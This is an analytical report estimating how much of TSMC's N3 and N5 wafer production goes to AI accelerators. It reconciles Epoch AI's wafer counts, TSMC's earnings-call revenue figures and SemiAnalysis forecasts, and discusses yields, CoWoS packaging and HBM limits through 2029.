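# The share of leading-edge chip production that goes to AI accelerators

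## Process nodes, wafers and what counts as an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip built to train or run AI models. The main examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, on the same production lines as processors for phones and PCs. The AI share of leading-edge production is the fraction of this combined output that goes to accelerators. TSMC does not publish this share, and outside analysts' estimates range from about 10% for 2025 to 86% for 2027. Those two estimates also measure different things.

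AI's share of leading-edge chip production affects how fast AI computing can grow. AI companies can expand by outbidding phone and PC makers for wafers that TSMC already produces, but if AI chips already use a large share of those wafers, few are left to bid for and growth has to wait for new factories.

### From wafer to accelerator

Chip factories build circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. They then cut each wafer into rectangular dies, each of which is one chip, so larger dies mean fewer chips per wafer. The machines that print the circuit patterns cannot expose much more than 850 mm² at a time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*. Nvidia designs close to that limit. Its A100 measures 826 mm² (Nvidia, 2020) and the A100's successor, the H100, measures 814 mm² (Nvidia, 2022). By simple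 geometry, a wafer fits about 60 dies of that size, or about 600 dies of 100 mm², which is roughly the size of a phone processor.

At advanced nodes, typically 50 to 85% of the dies on a wafer work, according to the research institute Epoch AI. This share, called the yield, is lower for larger dies because each one is more likely to contain a defect.

The working dies then go to packaging. For virtually all high-end accelerators this means CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC's method of mounting logic dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so that data can pass quickly between them. One accelerator may hold several large dies. Nvidia builds each GPU of its Blackwell generation from two dies of the maximum size, and Amazon's Trainium2 has two compute dies and four memory stacks, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. When a package fails, the logic dies inside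 it go to waste as well. Epoch AI allows for both kinds of loss when it converts accelerators into wafers:

wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Counts of chips sold are a poor guide to who uses the factories, so analysts count wafers instead. A wafer holds 60 dies of the maximum size, enough for 30 GPUs with two dies each. If 70% of dies and 90% of packages work, about 19 GPUs remain, and a million would need about 53,000 wafers. A million phone processors of 100 mm², at a yield of 85%, would need about 2,000 wafers. These yields are assumptions chosen for illustration.

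### Nodes and the companies that use them

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC labels its nodes with falling numbers (N7, N5, N3 and now N2), which don't measure anything on the chip. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area but costs more per wafer. SemiAnalysis estimated that moving from N5 to N3 increased density by about 56% and cost by about 35%, or roughly 15% more transistors per dollar, and called this the weakest improvement of any major node in over 50 years. The saving was so small that customers had no pressing reason to move early, and several backed away from their initial plans for N3.

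Each node is a family of variants. The original N3, now called N3B, had yield problems and few users beyond Apple. N3E, a cheaper version with fewer extreme-ultraviolet printing steps, was more widely adopted, and N3P came later. The "4 nm" processes belong to the N5 family, though they are often mistaken for a separate generation. The AnandTech article *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* describes 4N, the process used for the H100, as an updated version of N5 with a very modest gain in density. Epoch AI also groups 4 nm chips with N5.

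TSMC's output can serve as a proxy for the world's at these nodes because its only competitors, Samsung and Intel, produce far less. Analysts often put TSMC's share of advanced capacity at about 90%, though Epoch AI cautions that this figure may include 7 nm production and uses a range of 85 to 95% for 5 nm and below. This uncertainty has little effect on the estimate of accelerators' share. If TSMC made every accelerator and they used 10% of its wafers, they would use 9% of the world's at a 90% TSMC share, or 8.5 to 9.5% across Epoch AI's range.

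TSMC first used N3 for phone and PC chips, and began shipping it for revenue in 2023. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, from SemiAnalysis (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), lists the main customers. Apple uses the N3 family for its A17 to A19 iPhone processors and M3 to M5 Mac chips, and Qualcomm uses it for the Snapdragon 8 Elite series. MediaTek uses it for Dimensity phone chips and some car and PC chips, and Intel for its Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors. The older N5 family serves a similar mix. Epoch AI subtracts the largest AI designers' share from the combined N5 and N3 output, and gives Apple and Qualcomm as examples of customers that take the rest.

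Accelerators arrived on N3 later, as the table shows. It gives the process for the compute dies, the ones that do the arithmetic.

| Accelerator | Designer | Process of the compute dies | Node family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | N7 | N7 |
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | Nvidia | 4N | N5 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | Nvidia | 4NP | N5 |
| TPU v6 | Google | N5 | N5 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | N5 | N5 |
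| MI325X | AMD | N5 | N5 |
| MI350 series | AMD | N3P | N3 |
| TPU v7 | Google | N3E | N3 |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | N3P | N3 |
| Rubin | Nvidia | N3P | N3 |

Nvidia and AMD state the process nodes of their own chips up to Blackwell and the MI350. The entries for TPU v6 and Trainium2 come from Epoch AI, and those for TPU v7, Trainium3 and Rubin come from Chiam and colleagues. Amazon confirmed in *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) that Trainium3 is a 3 nm-class chip. Like Blackwell, Rubin uses two dies at the size limit, each around 800 mm².

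A single accelerator can also contain dies made on different nodes. In the MI350, AMD stacks eight N3P compute dies on two larger dies made on the older N6 process. The N6 dies hold cache memory and connections that gain little from a newer node. A count of N5 and N3 wafers would include the compute dies but not the N6 dies. Chiam and colleagues expect AMD's next generation, the MI400, to use both N2 and N3 dies.

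Calculating the share for earlier years takes more care. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, but *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, Lynskey's slides on the history of these chips, dates volume production to 2023. Some of the AI chips made in 2022 and part of 2023 were therefore still A100s on N7. A share calculated from N5 and N3 alone leaves them out, so some of the rise it would show between 2022 and 2024 comes from existing production moving to newer nodes. Epoch AI avoids most of this problem by starting its series in the first quarter of 2024.

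### Four choices behind any published share

An estimate of AI's share of leading-edge production depends on which nodes the total includes, which chips count as AI chips, whether to measure production in wafers or dollars, and what date to assign each wafer. None of these choices has a single right answer, but each can change the result substantially.

The main options for the total are N3 wafers alone or N5 and N3 wafers together. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts both families, since current accelerators use both. Chiam and colleagues count only N3, because that is where they see the shortage. The effect of counting only N3 depends on the year. While Nvidia was building Hopper and Blackwell in the N5 family, an N3 figure missed most accelerator production. Once the main designers move to N3, the same figure is well above AI's share of the two families together, because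 it excludes a large number of N5 wafers made for other customers.

The definition of an AI chip is harder to settle because accelerators are installed alongside other chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 GPUs, 36 host CPUs (the general-purpose processors that feed the GPUs) and switch chips that connect them. Epoch AI counts only accelerators, and only those from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so its figure also omits chips from smaller designers such as Meta and Microsoft. Chiam and colleagues use the wider category of AI-related chips, which includes host CPUs and networking chips. The choice matters more with Rubin than before, because the accompanying Vera CPU uses N3P for all its silicon and several of the new network switches are also on N3. The narrow definition is suited to estimating how many accelerators the world can make, but the wider one is better for estimating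 how many wafers AI takes from phones and PCs, since a host CPU in an AI rack also uses N3 capacity. TSMC's reporting category, high-performance computing (HPC), is wider still and includes ordinary server and PC processors.

Counting dollars instead of wafers usually raises the AI share. Wafer prices explain only a little of this, since Epoch AI's central estimates are $20,000 for an N3 wafer and $17,500 for an N5 wafer, regardless of the buyer. Packaging makes a larger difference. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the four designers' accelerators in 2025 included $7.0 billion of logic wafers and $8.3 billion of CoWoS packaging, which phone processors do not use. Including packaging therefore more than doubles the AI spending without changing the number of logic wafers. Using TSMC's whole revenue as the total lowers the AI share, because it includes older nodes.

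The AI share for a given year depends on how wafers are dated, because production is growing and testing, packaging and assembly take weeks between a finished wafer and a sold accelerator. In its methodology, Epoch AI assumes a gap of about ten weeks and assigns each wafer to the quarter in which it was finished, which gives an AI share of about 10% for 2025. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI started from the chips of 2025, assumed a gap of 16 weeks, and compared them with the wafers finished between about September 2024 and August 2025, which gave about 12%. Both results imply close to 400,000 accelerator wafers. The shares differ because the total was 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers in the earlier window, but about 3.8 million in calendar 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

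A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can change the result. Suppose a factory finishes 100 wafers in a year, 60 on N5 and 40 on N3. Accelerators use 4 of the N5 wafers and 16 of the N3 wafers. Host CPUs and networking chips for AI use another 4 on N3, and phones and PCs use the rest. Five of the accelerator wafers are finished too late for their chips to reach customers that year, and no accelerator stock was left over from the year before. Every wafer costs $20,000, and packaging adds another $20,000 for each accelerator wafer.

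| What the analyst counts | AI | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, N5 and N3, dated by sale of the chip | 15 wafers | 100 wafers | 15% |
| Accelerators, N5 and N3, dated by completion | 20 wafers | 100 wafers | 20% |
| Accelerators, N3 only, dated by completion | 16 wafers | 40 wafers | 40% |
| The same, plus host CPUs and networking | 20 wafers | 40 wafers | 50% |
| The same, in dollars with packaging | $720,000 | $1,120,000 | 64% |

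The factory's output is identical in every row. The largest single jump, from 20% to 40%, comes from dropping N5 out of the total.

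## What TSMC's revenue figures show

TSMC says on its earnings calls roughly what percentage of its revenue comes from AI accelerators. It also splits revenue by product type and by process node, but it does not combine the two splits, so outsiders cannot see directly how much N3 or N5 revenue comes from AI. Converting the revenue share into a wafer share takes several assumptions, which leave a range of about 12 to 37% for 2025.

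### AI accelerators as a share of revenue

In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* on 20 July 2023, chief executive C.C. Wei said that "server AI processors" made up about 6% of the company's total revenue. He defined them as CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators that perform training and inference (building and running AI models). He expected this revenue to grow by close to 50% a year for five years and to reach a low-teens percentage of the total.

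TSMC had changed the definition by its call of 16 January 2025. According to the notes in Longport's *TSMC*, the company now counted "AI accelerators", meaning GPUs, custom AI chips and HBM controllers for data centers. HBM controllers are logic chips that manage stacks of memory. The new definition excluded CPUs and added HBM controllers, so the figures before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

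TSMC's AI accelerator revenue tripled in 2024 while its total revenue rose 30% to $90 billion, according to Quartr's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSM) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2026). AI accelerators' share was 6% in 2023, so their 2024 share was 6% × 3 ÷ 1.3, or about 14%. This estimate could easily be off by a point or two, because the 6% was a mid-year figure under the older definition. Even so, the share seems to have reached the low teens in 2024, about four years earlier than Wei had forecast.

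In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 15 January 2026, Wei said that AI accelerators accounted for a "high-teens percent" of TSMC's 2025 revenue, which totaled $122 billion. If high-teens means 17 to 19%, AI accelerators brought in $21 to 23 billion.

| Year | Date of call | What TSMC counted | Share of total revenue | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
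| 2023 | 20 July 2023 | CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators used for training and inference | About 6% | $4 billion |
| 2024 | 16 January 2025 | Data-center GPUs, custom AI chips and HBM controllers | About 14% (calculated from growth) | $13 billion |
| 2025 | 15 January 2026 | AI accelerators (definition not repeated) | High teens | $21–23 billion |

These amounts imply that AI accelerator revenue grew roughly 65 to 85% in 2025, although TSMC had expected it to double. The shortfall may not be real, because revenue would have almost exactly doubled if the AI share was 13% in 2024 and 19% in 2025. The percentages show the direction of the AI share, but they are stated too loosely to measure one year's growth.

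### Why high-performance computing is a poor substitute

TSMC reports HPC revenue every quarter as an exact percentage, while its AI figure is vaguer, but HPC includes much more than AI accelerators. HPC brought in 58% of revenue in 2025, about three times the share from AI accelerators. The category's other products, such as PC processors, brought in about 40% of TSMC's revenue. Their share was already nearly as large in the second quarter of 2023, when HPC made up 44% of revenue and server AI processors about 6%.

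Growth in HPC revenue is also a poor measure of growth in AI. HPC revenue rose 48% in 2025, adding well over $20 billion, and AI accelerators contributed less than half of that increase, about $8 to 11 billion. Some of the rest still depended on AI. When an analyst asked about networking chips and general servers in January 2026, Wei replied that TSMC calls such products non-AI but they are related to AI.

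The table shows HPC and smartphone sales as percentages of total revenue, and sales from the main nodes as percentages of wafer revenue, which excludes packaging and other services. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the January call and from TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Those for the third quarter of 2026 come from the Chinese transcript published by 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*.

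| Period | HPC | Smartphone | N2 | N3 | N5 | N7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 44% | 33% | – | – | 30% | 23% |
| Q3 2025 | 57% | 30% | – | 23% | 37% | 14% |
| Full year 2025 | 58% | 29% | – | 24% | 36% | 14% |
| Q1 2026 | 61% | 26% | – | 25% | 36% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 66% | 22% | 3% | 30% | 33% | 11% |
| Q3 2026 | 68% | 21% | 8% | 33% | 28% | 10% |

Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue fell from 30% in the third quarter of 2025 to 21% in the third quarter of 2026, but smartphone revenue hardly changed. It went from about $9.9 billion to $9.8 billion, while total revenue rose from $33.1 billion to $46.7 billion. HPC revenue rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion, which accounts for nearly all of TSMC's growth.

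If phone makers paid more per wafer in 2026, flat revenue means they bought fewer wafers. An analyst on the January 2026 call estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had already risen by around 20% in 2025 through price increases and the shift to advanced nodes. Weaker demand may also have reduced phone makers' purchases. Wei said in April that high memory prices had softened the phone and PC markets somewhat, though high-end phones, the part of the market that TSMC mostly supplies, continued to do better.

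N5's share of wafer revenue fell from 36% in 2025 to 28% in the third quarter of 2026, while N3's share rose from 24% to 33%. This fits with accelerators such as Rubin and Trainium3 moving to N3, and Wei said TSMC was adding N3 capacity because of HPC and AI applications. TSMC was also converting N5 equipment to make N3 wafers. However, phone and PC chips use N3 too, so AI alone may not explain the rise.

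### From revenue to wafers in 2025

Dividing AI accelerator revenue by revenue from N3 and N5 wafers gives a rough estimate of accelerators' share of leading-edge production. The two nodes accounted for 60% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025, but the company did not give total wafer revenue in dollars on its January call. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang did say that advanced packaging contributed slightly over 10% of total revenue. Assuming that masks, testing and other services contributed about another 3%, wafer revenue was about $106 billion, of which N3 and N5 accounted for about $63.5 billion.

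The main difficulty is that TSMC's AI revenue appears to include packaging, while the $63.5 billion does not. One way to correct for this is to subtract all advanced packaging revenue, about $12.8 billion, from the AI figure. The table gives the result with and without this subtraction.

| | If AI was 17% of revenue | If AI was 19% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator revenue | $20.7 billion | $23.2 billion |
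| As a share of N3 and N5 wafer revenue | 33% | 37% |
| AI revenue minus all advanced packaging | $7.9 billion | $10.4 billion |
| As a share of N3 and N5 wafer revenue | 12% | 16% |

Both rows of percentages are extremes. The higher one counts packaging revenue as wafer revenue. The lower one assumes that all advanced packaging revenue came from accelerators, although TSMC also packages other chips this way. Subtracting only Epoch AI's $8.3 billion estimate for CoWoS packaging gives a figure in between, $12.4 to 14.9 billion, or 20 to 23% of N3 and N5 wafer revenue.

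Packaging accounts for most of the width of the range, about 20 percentage points, but other assumptions matter too:

- **The meaning of "high-teens".** Each percentage point of total revenue is worth $1.2 billion, which moves the result by about two points.
- **AI revenue from other nodes.** AMD's MI350 contains N6 dies, and TSMC also counts HBM controllers as AI, whatever node they use. If a tenth of AI wafer revenue came from outside N3 and N5, the middle estimate would fall from 20–23% to 18–21%.
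- **Wafer prices.** A revenue share equals a wafer share only if AI customers pay the average price. Most accelerators in 2025 used N5, which is cheaper than N3. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, a 20% share of revenue would be about 21% of wafers if all of them were on N5. If TSMC charges AI customers more than others for the same wafer, their share of wafers is lower.
- **Total wafer revenue.** Without the 3% allowance for other services, N3 and N5 earned about $65.5 billion, and the top of the range falls from 37% to 35%.

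The middle estimate is still about twice Epoch AI's figure of 10% of wafers for 2025. It starts from the $21 to 23 billion implied by TSMC's statement, while Epoch AI's estimates of logic wafers and packaging for the four designers add up to $15.3 billion. Part of the $5 to 8 billion gap could come from accelerators from smaller designers, HBM controllers, dies on older nodes, and wafers that TSMC sold in 2025 for accelerators that reached customers in 2026. Epoch AI may also have assumed wafer or packaging prices that were too low. TSMC's revenue figures don't show how much each of these explanations contributes, and only some of them would mean that Epoch AI had undercounted wafers.

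### What the guidance implies for 2029

On the January 2026 call, Wei forecast that AI accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year between 2024 and 2029. He expected total revenue to grow by nearly 25% a year. These are compound rates, so the AI share of revenue in 2029 is:

2029 share = 2024 share × ((1 + AI growth) ÷ (1 + total growth))⁵

Assuming a 2024 share of 14% and total revenue growth of 25% a year, AI accelerators would make up 41% of TSMC's revenue in 2029 if their revenue grows 55% a year, and 45% if it grows 58% a year. That would be about $113 billion to $124 billion of a total of $275 billion. If the 2024 share was 13%, the range would be 38% to 42%.

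TSMC's guidance a year earlier implied a smaller share, about 36% in 2029. It had forecast that AI revenue would grow by a mid-forties percentage each year and that total revenue would grow by 20% a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Projects 20% Revenue CAGR Over the Next Five Years* (2025). By October 2025, Wei was already saying that AI growth looked a little better than the mid-forties.

Total revenue has since grown much faster than 25% a year. It rose 35.9% in 2025, and 张 reports that in October 2026 TSMC's executives expected growth of about 44% for 2026, which would bring it to about $176 billion. Reaching $275 billion in 2029 would take growth of only 16% a year from there. If total revenue instead grew 25% a year from 2026, it would reach about $343 billion by 2029, and the AI revenue in the January guidance would be only 33 to 36% of it. AI revenue would have to grow 62 to 65%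 a year from 2024 to keep the share at 41 to 45%.

Growth in TSMC's total revenue would also limit the rise in AI's share in 2026. If AI accelerator revenue grew by 57% and total revenue by 44%, an AI share of 18% would rise only to about 20%. For the share to reach 25% with the same growth in total revenue, AI revenue would have to double.

Wei has indicated twice since January that AI growth will exceed the guidance. In July 2026 he declined to give analysts a number because the forecast kept rising, but he called growth "stronger than what we said before". When analyst Laura Chen asked again on the October call, Wei answered that the rate "probably will be higher" than the mid-to-high fifties, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026), which reports no new figure. It is therefore unclear whether AI growth has risen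 enough to offset the faster growth in total revenue, so 41 to 45% is still a reasonable reading of the guidance but not a lower bound.

Wei added in October that TSMC's measure of AI accelerators excludes server CPUs. This omission is becoming more important. In July he had said that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in many steps, was renewing demand for CPUs in AI data centers. These CPUs use the same leading-edge nodes, and Wei said that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafer supply among CPUs, GPUs and other AI processors. Including these CPUs would make the AI share higher than the one in the guidance, both now and in 2029.

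## Epoch AI's wafer count for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimates that accelerators used about 7.1% of the world's N3 and N5 wafers in 2024 and about 10% in 2025. It works out how many wafers were needed for the chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold, then compares that number with an estimate of all N3 and N5 production. The 2025 figure is more likely to be too low than too high, but a share above about 14% would require unusually poor yields or more packaging capacity than TSMC seems to have had.

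### Total production

Epoch AI estimates TSMC's wafer output by dividing the company's quarterly revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price, $20,000 for N3 and $17,500 for N5. In the fourth quarter of 2025, N3 revenue of $8.01 billion gives 400,000 wafers, and N5 revenue of $10.08 billion gives 576,000. Dividing by 0.9, the central estimate of TSMC's share of world capacity, gives worldwide estimates of 445,000 and 640,000. The quarterly estimates add up as follows.

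| Year | N3 wafers worldwide | N5 wafers worldwide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.79 million | 1.70 million | 2.50 million |
| 2025 | 1.42 million | 2.41 million | 3.83 million |

The revenue figures behind the 2025 row add up to $63.5 billion, which matches the earlier estimate from TSMC's annual percentages. The two methods therefore differ only in how much of that total they attribute to AI.

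### From chips sold to wafers used

The chip counts come from a separate Epoch AI dataset. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides revenue from AI chips by estimated selling prices. For Google, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which handles the TPU's physical design and orders production from TSMC. For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's February 2026 statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed".

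Epoch AI moves each quarter's demand back by ten weeks, or about 77% of a quarter, to match sales with when the wafers were finished. If Nvidia sold a million GPUs between April and June, the wafers for 770,000 of them would count toward January to March. Epoch AI gives this lag as 12 weeks in its FAQ, but the two-week difference has little effect on an annual total.

Sales figures also exclude chips that a company has built but not yet sold. In January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished products and another $8.8 billion of unfinished ones. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of this stock to GPUs and estimates the number of chips by dividing by the production cost of each. For AMD, it uses sales in early 2026 and a share of the finished stock that remained afterward. Google and Amazon leave manufacturing to partners, so their balance sheets don't include unsold chips. Epoch AI instead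 projects their shipments for the first quarter of 2026, about 441,000 TPUs and 390,000 Trainium chips, and assigns most of those wafers to late 2025.

Epoch AI also adjusts its count for export controls. When the United States restricted sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, a weaker Hopper chip for the Chinese market. Epoch AI converts this write-off into 600,000 to 700,000 chips and adds them to the quarters in which TSMC made their wafers. It treats AMD's restricted MI308X chips similarly. It also assigns production dates to about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025.

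The last step converts the number of chips into a number of wafers, allowing for faulty dies and failed packages. For example, Epoch AI's cost estimate for Nvidia's B200 assumes two dies of about 800 mm² each, a die yield of 40 to 70% centered on 60%, and a packaging yield of 65 to 95%. The number of dies per wafer below is a geometric estimate that allows for 3 mm of unusable edge, as Epoch AI does.

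| Step | Assumption | Result per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the wafer | Two 800 mm² dies per B200 | 62 dies, enough for 31 B200s |
| Discard faulty dies | 60% die yield | Enough for 18.6 B200s |
| Discard failed packages | 80% packaging yield, the middle of the range | 14.9 finished B200s |

A million B200s would therefore need about 67,000 wafers. That number would fall to 49,000 if both yields were at the top of their ranges and rise to 124,000 if both were at the bottom. Packaging yields improved during 2025, so later B200s probably needed fewer wafers than earlier ones.

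The estimate of 62 dies per wafer seems about right. At $17,000 per wafer, it implies that the two dies in a B200 cost $914 before packaging losses, close to the $900 in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* gives roughly 72 per wafer for a slightly smaller die. Adjusted for size, that would be about 68 B200 dies, which would lower the wafer count by 9%.

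Yields and prices are uncertain for every chip, so Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from their ranges and reports the median.

### Why packaging and memory were the limit

Accelerators used a small share of leading-edge wafers but most of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, with HBM measured by value.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
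| N3 and N5 wafers, all four designers | 7.1% | 10% |
| N3 and N5 wafers, Nvidia alone | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| CoWoS, all four designers | – | 87% |
| CoWoS, Nvidia alone | 53% | 59% |
| HBM, all four designers | 66% | 90% |
| HBM, Nvidia alone | 46% | 69% |

AI accelerators used about 177,000 leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 390,000 in 2025. Their use more than doubled, but the increase made up only about 16% of the growth in total production. Other customers received about 1.1 million more wafers in 2025 than in 2024, so AI was not yet shrinking the supply for phones and PCs. According to Epoch AI, Apple probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers together.

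These shares suggest that packaging and memory limited accelerator production, because little of either went to other uses and could be diverted. Doubling accelerator output in 2025 would have required 20% of leading-edge wafers, but 174% of CoWoS capacity and 180% of the HBM supply. CoWoS was scarcer at first. The four designers used 98% of it in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next quarter, before TSMC's expansion brought their share down to 83 to 86%. HBM then became scarcer, and by the fourth quarter of 2025 they were using 97% of it.

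TSMC's leading-edge lines were already busy, but AI companies could outbid other customers for wafers, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a "softer constraint". AI companies could afford to pay more because doubling wafer prices would have added roughly $1,000 to the cost of making a B200, which Nvidia reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000.

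### The 12% figure and the lack of data for 2026

Epoch AI's other figure for 2025, about 12%, is older than the 10% figure. Researcher Venkat Somala's Epoch AI author page dates the 12% figure to 12 March 2026 and the launch of the dataset behind the 10% figure to 8 May.

Both figures imply around 390,000 accelerator wafers, but the March figure divides them by the smaller total for the year to August 2025. The newer method is more consistent. In March, Epoch AI added the year's increase in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to the chips they had sold. Some of the unfinished chips in those inventories must have used wafers made after August 2025. The total left out those wafers, so the share was too high. The 12% probably also includes too many Trainium2 chips, because Epoch AI cut its count of them from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million on 23 March.

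The launch announcement for the dataset contains a third figure, about 11% for 2024 and 2025, but the detailed results average about 9% over the two years. The 10% for 2025 is the best of these figures because it comes with a full method and quarterly data.

No equivalent figure exists for 2026. As of 26 November, Epoch AI's dataset ended with the fourth quarter of 2025, but its chip counts suggest much higher wafer use in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, 31% more than the 4.5 million it sold in 2025. Wafer use should grow faster than that, because many of the chips sold in 2025 were Hoppers, which have one large die, while Blackwell and Rubin chips have two. Broadcom's TPU shipments reached about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, up about 65% from the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI.

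### How far the 10% could be wrong

Total production is the easier part of the estimate to check. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's N3 shipments in 2025 at about 1.19 million wafers. Epoch AI's estimates are 4 to 13% higher in each quarter and 8% higher over the year. Epoch AI suggests that TSMC's average N3 price may have been above $20,000 at times. Using the SemiAnalysis figures would raise accelerators' share only to 10.3%. Setting wafer prices and TSMC's market share to the ends of Epoch AI's ranges gives a share between 8.4 and 11.5%.

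The chip counts have several gaps, most of which make the share too low:

- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, but Epoch AI counts 2.54 million. At 14.9 per wafer, the missing GPUs would need about 31,000 wafers, or 0.8 percentage points. Its Hopper count is about 300,000 too high, which would offset roughly a quarter of this.
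- The dataset leaves out Amazon's Trainium3. Morgan Stanley forecast in early 2025 that TSMC would make about 180,000 that year. Even if each used as much silicon as a B200, they would add only 0.3 points.
- Epoch AI also omits designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Intel. It thinks that the chip families missing from its sales data provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If they used 10% of all accelerator wafers, the share would rise by 1.1 points.
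- Nvidia's stock figures date from late January 2026, so they include some wafers made after the end of 2025. This makes the share slightly too high.

The discrepancy with TSMC's own revenue is larger. Epoch AI's estimate of $15.3 billion for the four designers' logic wafers and packaging in 2025 is $5 to 8 billion less than the AI revenue implied by TSMC's "high-teens" statement. If undercounted wafers explained the whole gap, accelerators would have used about 18 to 21% of the world's N3 and N5 production.

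Packaging capacity makes such a large undercount unlikely. Accelerators need CoWoS packaging, and the four designers already account for 87% of it. Even if all the remaining capacity went to accelerators missing from the count, including them would raise the number of accelerators by only 15%. The missing accelerators' wafers and packaging would cost about $2.3 billion, and the AI share would rise from 10% to 11.5%.

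Higher prices could explain more of the gap without any additional AI wafers. Epoch AI assumes in its B200 analysis that CoWoS brings in 70 to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue, which was about $12.8 billion in 2025. At the top of that range, the four designers' 87% share would be worth $9.5 billion, $1.2 billion more than Epoch AI's estimate of $8.3 billion. Logic wafers at $19,000 each, the top of the range for N5, would add another $0.6 billion. Higher prices cannot explain the whole gap, because the wafers would have to cost over $30,000 each.

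Missing accelerators and higher prices could together explain about $4 billion of the gap, leaving roughly $1 to 4 billion unexplained. Some of the remainder probably comes from products that TSMC counts as AI but a count of N3 and N5 accelerator wafers leaves out, such as HBM controllers and the older-node dies in AMD's chips. Epoch AI includes the cost of the controllers in its $31.5 billion figure for HBM spending. Each 1% of that spending that went to TSMC would explain $0.3 billion of the gap.

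AI companies may have bought wafers in 2025 and stored the dies until packaging became available. This possibility is more important because it would add accelerator wafers to the 2025 count. Epoch AI includes Nvidia's unfinished chips but has no inventory figures for Google or Amazon, both of which were preparing to increase production in 2026.

Die yields could also be lower than the 60% average that Epoch AI assumes. At 50%, each accelerator would need 20% more wafers. Combined with 15% more accelerators, that would raise the share to about 14%, or 16% if total production was also at the bottom of its range. With the central estimate of total production, a share of 18 to 21% would require either die yields of 33 to 38%, below the range that Epoch AI considers plausible for the B200, or a large stock of unpackaged dies. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the CoWoS limit rests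 on analysts' estimates. Still, a range of 10 to 14% for 2025 fits the evidence better than the roughly 20% that revenue alone might suggest.

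## Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and the limits on supply

SemiAnalysis expects AI-related chips to take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. For N3 and N5 combined, the 2026 forecast works out to about 36%, with a plausible range of 31% to 41%. From 2027 onward, the share depends mostly on how fast TSMC opens new factories and how many phone chips move to N2.

### Why AI is taking over N3

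Chiam and colleagues published the forecast in March 2026. Nearly all the main accelerator families are reaching N3 at about the same time, while phone makers are moving their newest processors to N2.

Google was the first large AI customer on N3, with TPU v7 in production in 2025, and TPU v8 will stay on that node. Amazon began production of Trainium3 wafers in early 2026 and aims to raise output sharply in the second half of the year. Nvidia's Rubin contributes most to the growth, even though Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. Much of Rubin's growth therefore falls in 2027, which helps explain the jump to 86%.

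Phones and CPUs take most of the other 40% in 2026, and phones alone account for 437,000 wafers. In 2027 all these customers together get 14%. Phone makers had already planned part of their move to N2, but Chiam and colleagues think the N3 shortage is speeding it up.

### What outsiders can check

SemiAnalysis sells access to its models, so readers without a subscription cannot check the chip volumes, yields or total N3 output behind the two percentages, but they can compare the forecast with other evidence, including SemiAnalysis's own earlier work.

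In January 2026, *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) predicted that Nvidia would use more N3 wafers than Apple by the fourth quarter of 2027. This is hard to reconcile with the March forecast, which leaves only 14% of N3 for Apple and every other non-AI customer in 2027. If Nvidia stayed behind Apple for most of that year, it would also use less than 14%, and other AI chips would have to account for over 72%, which cannot be right if Rubin is the main source of growth. SemiAnalysis seems to have raised its estimate of AI demand sharply within two months.

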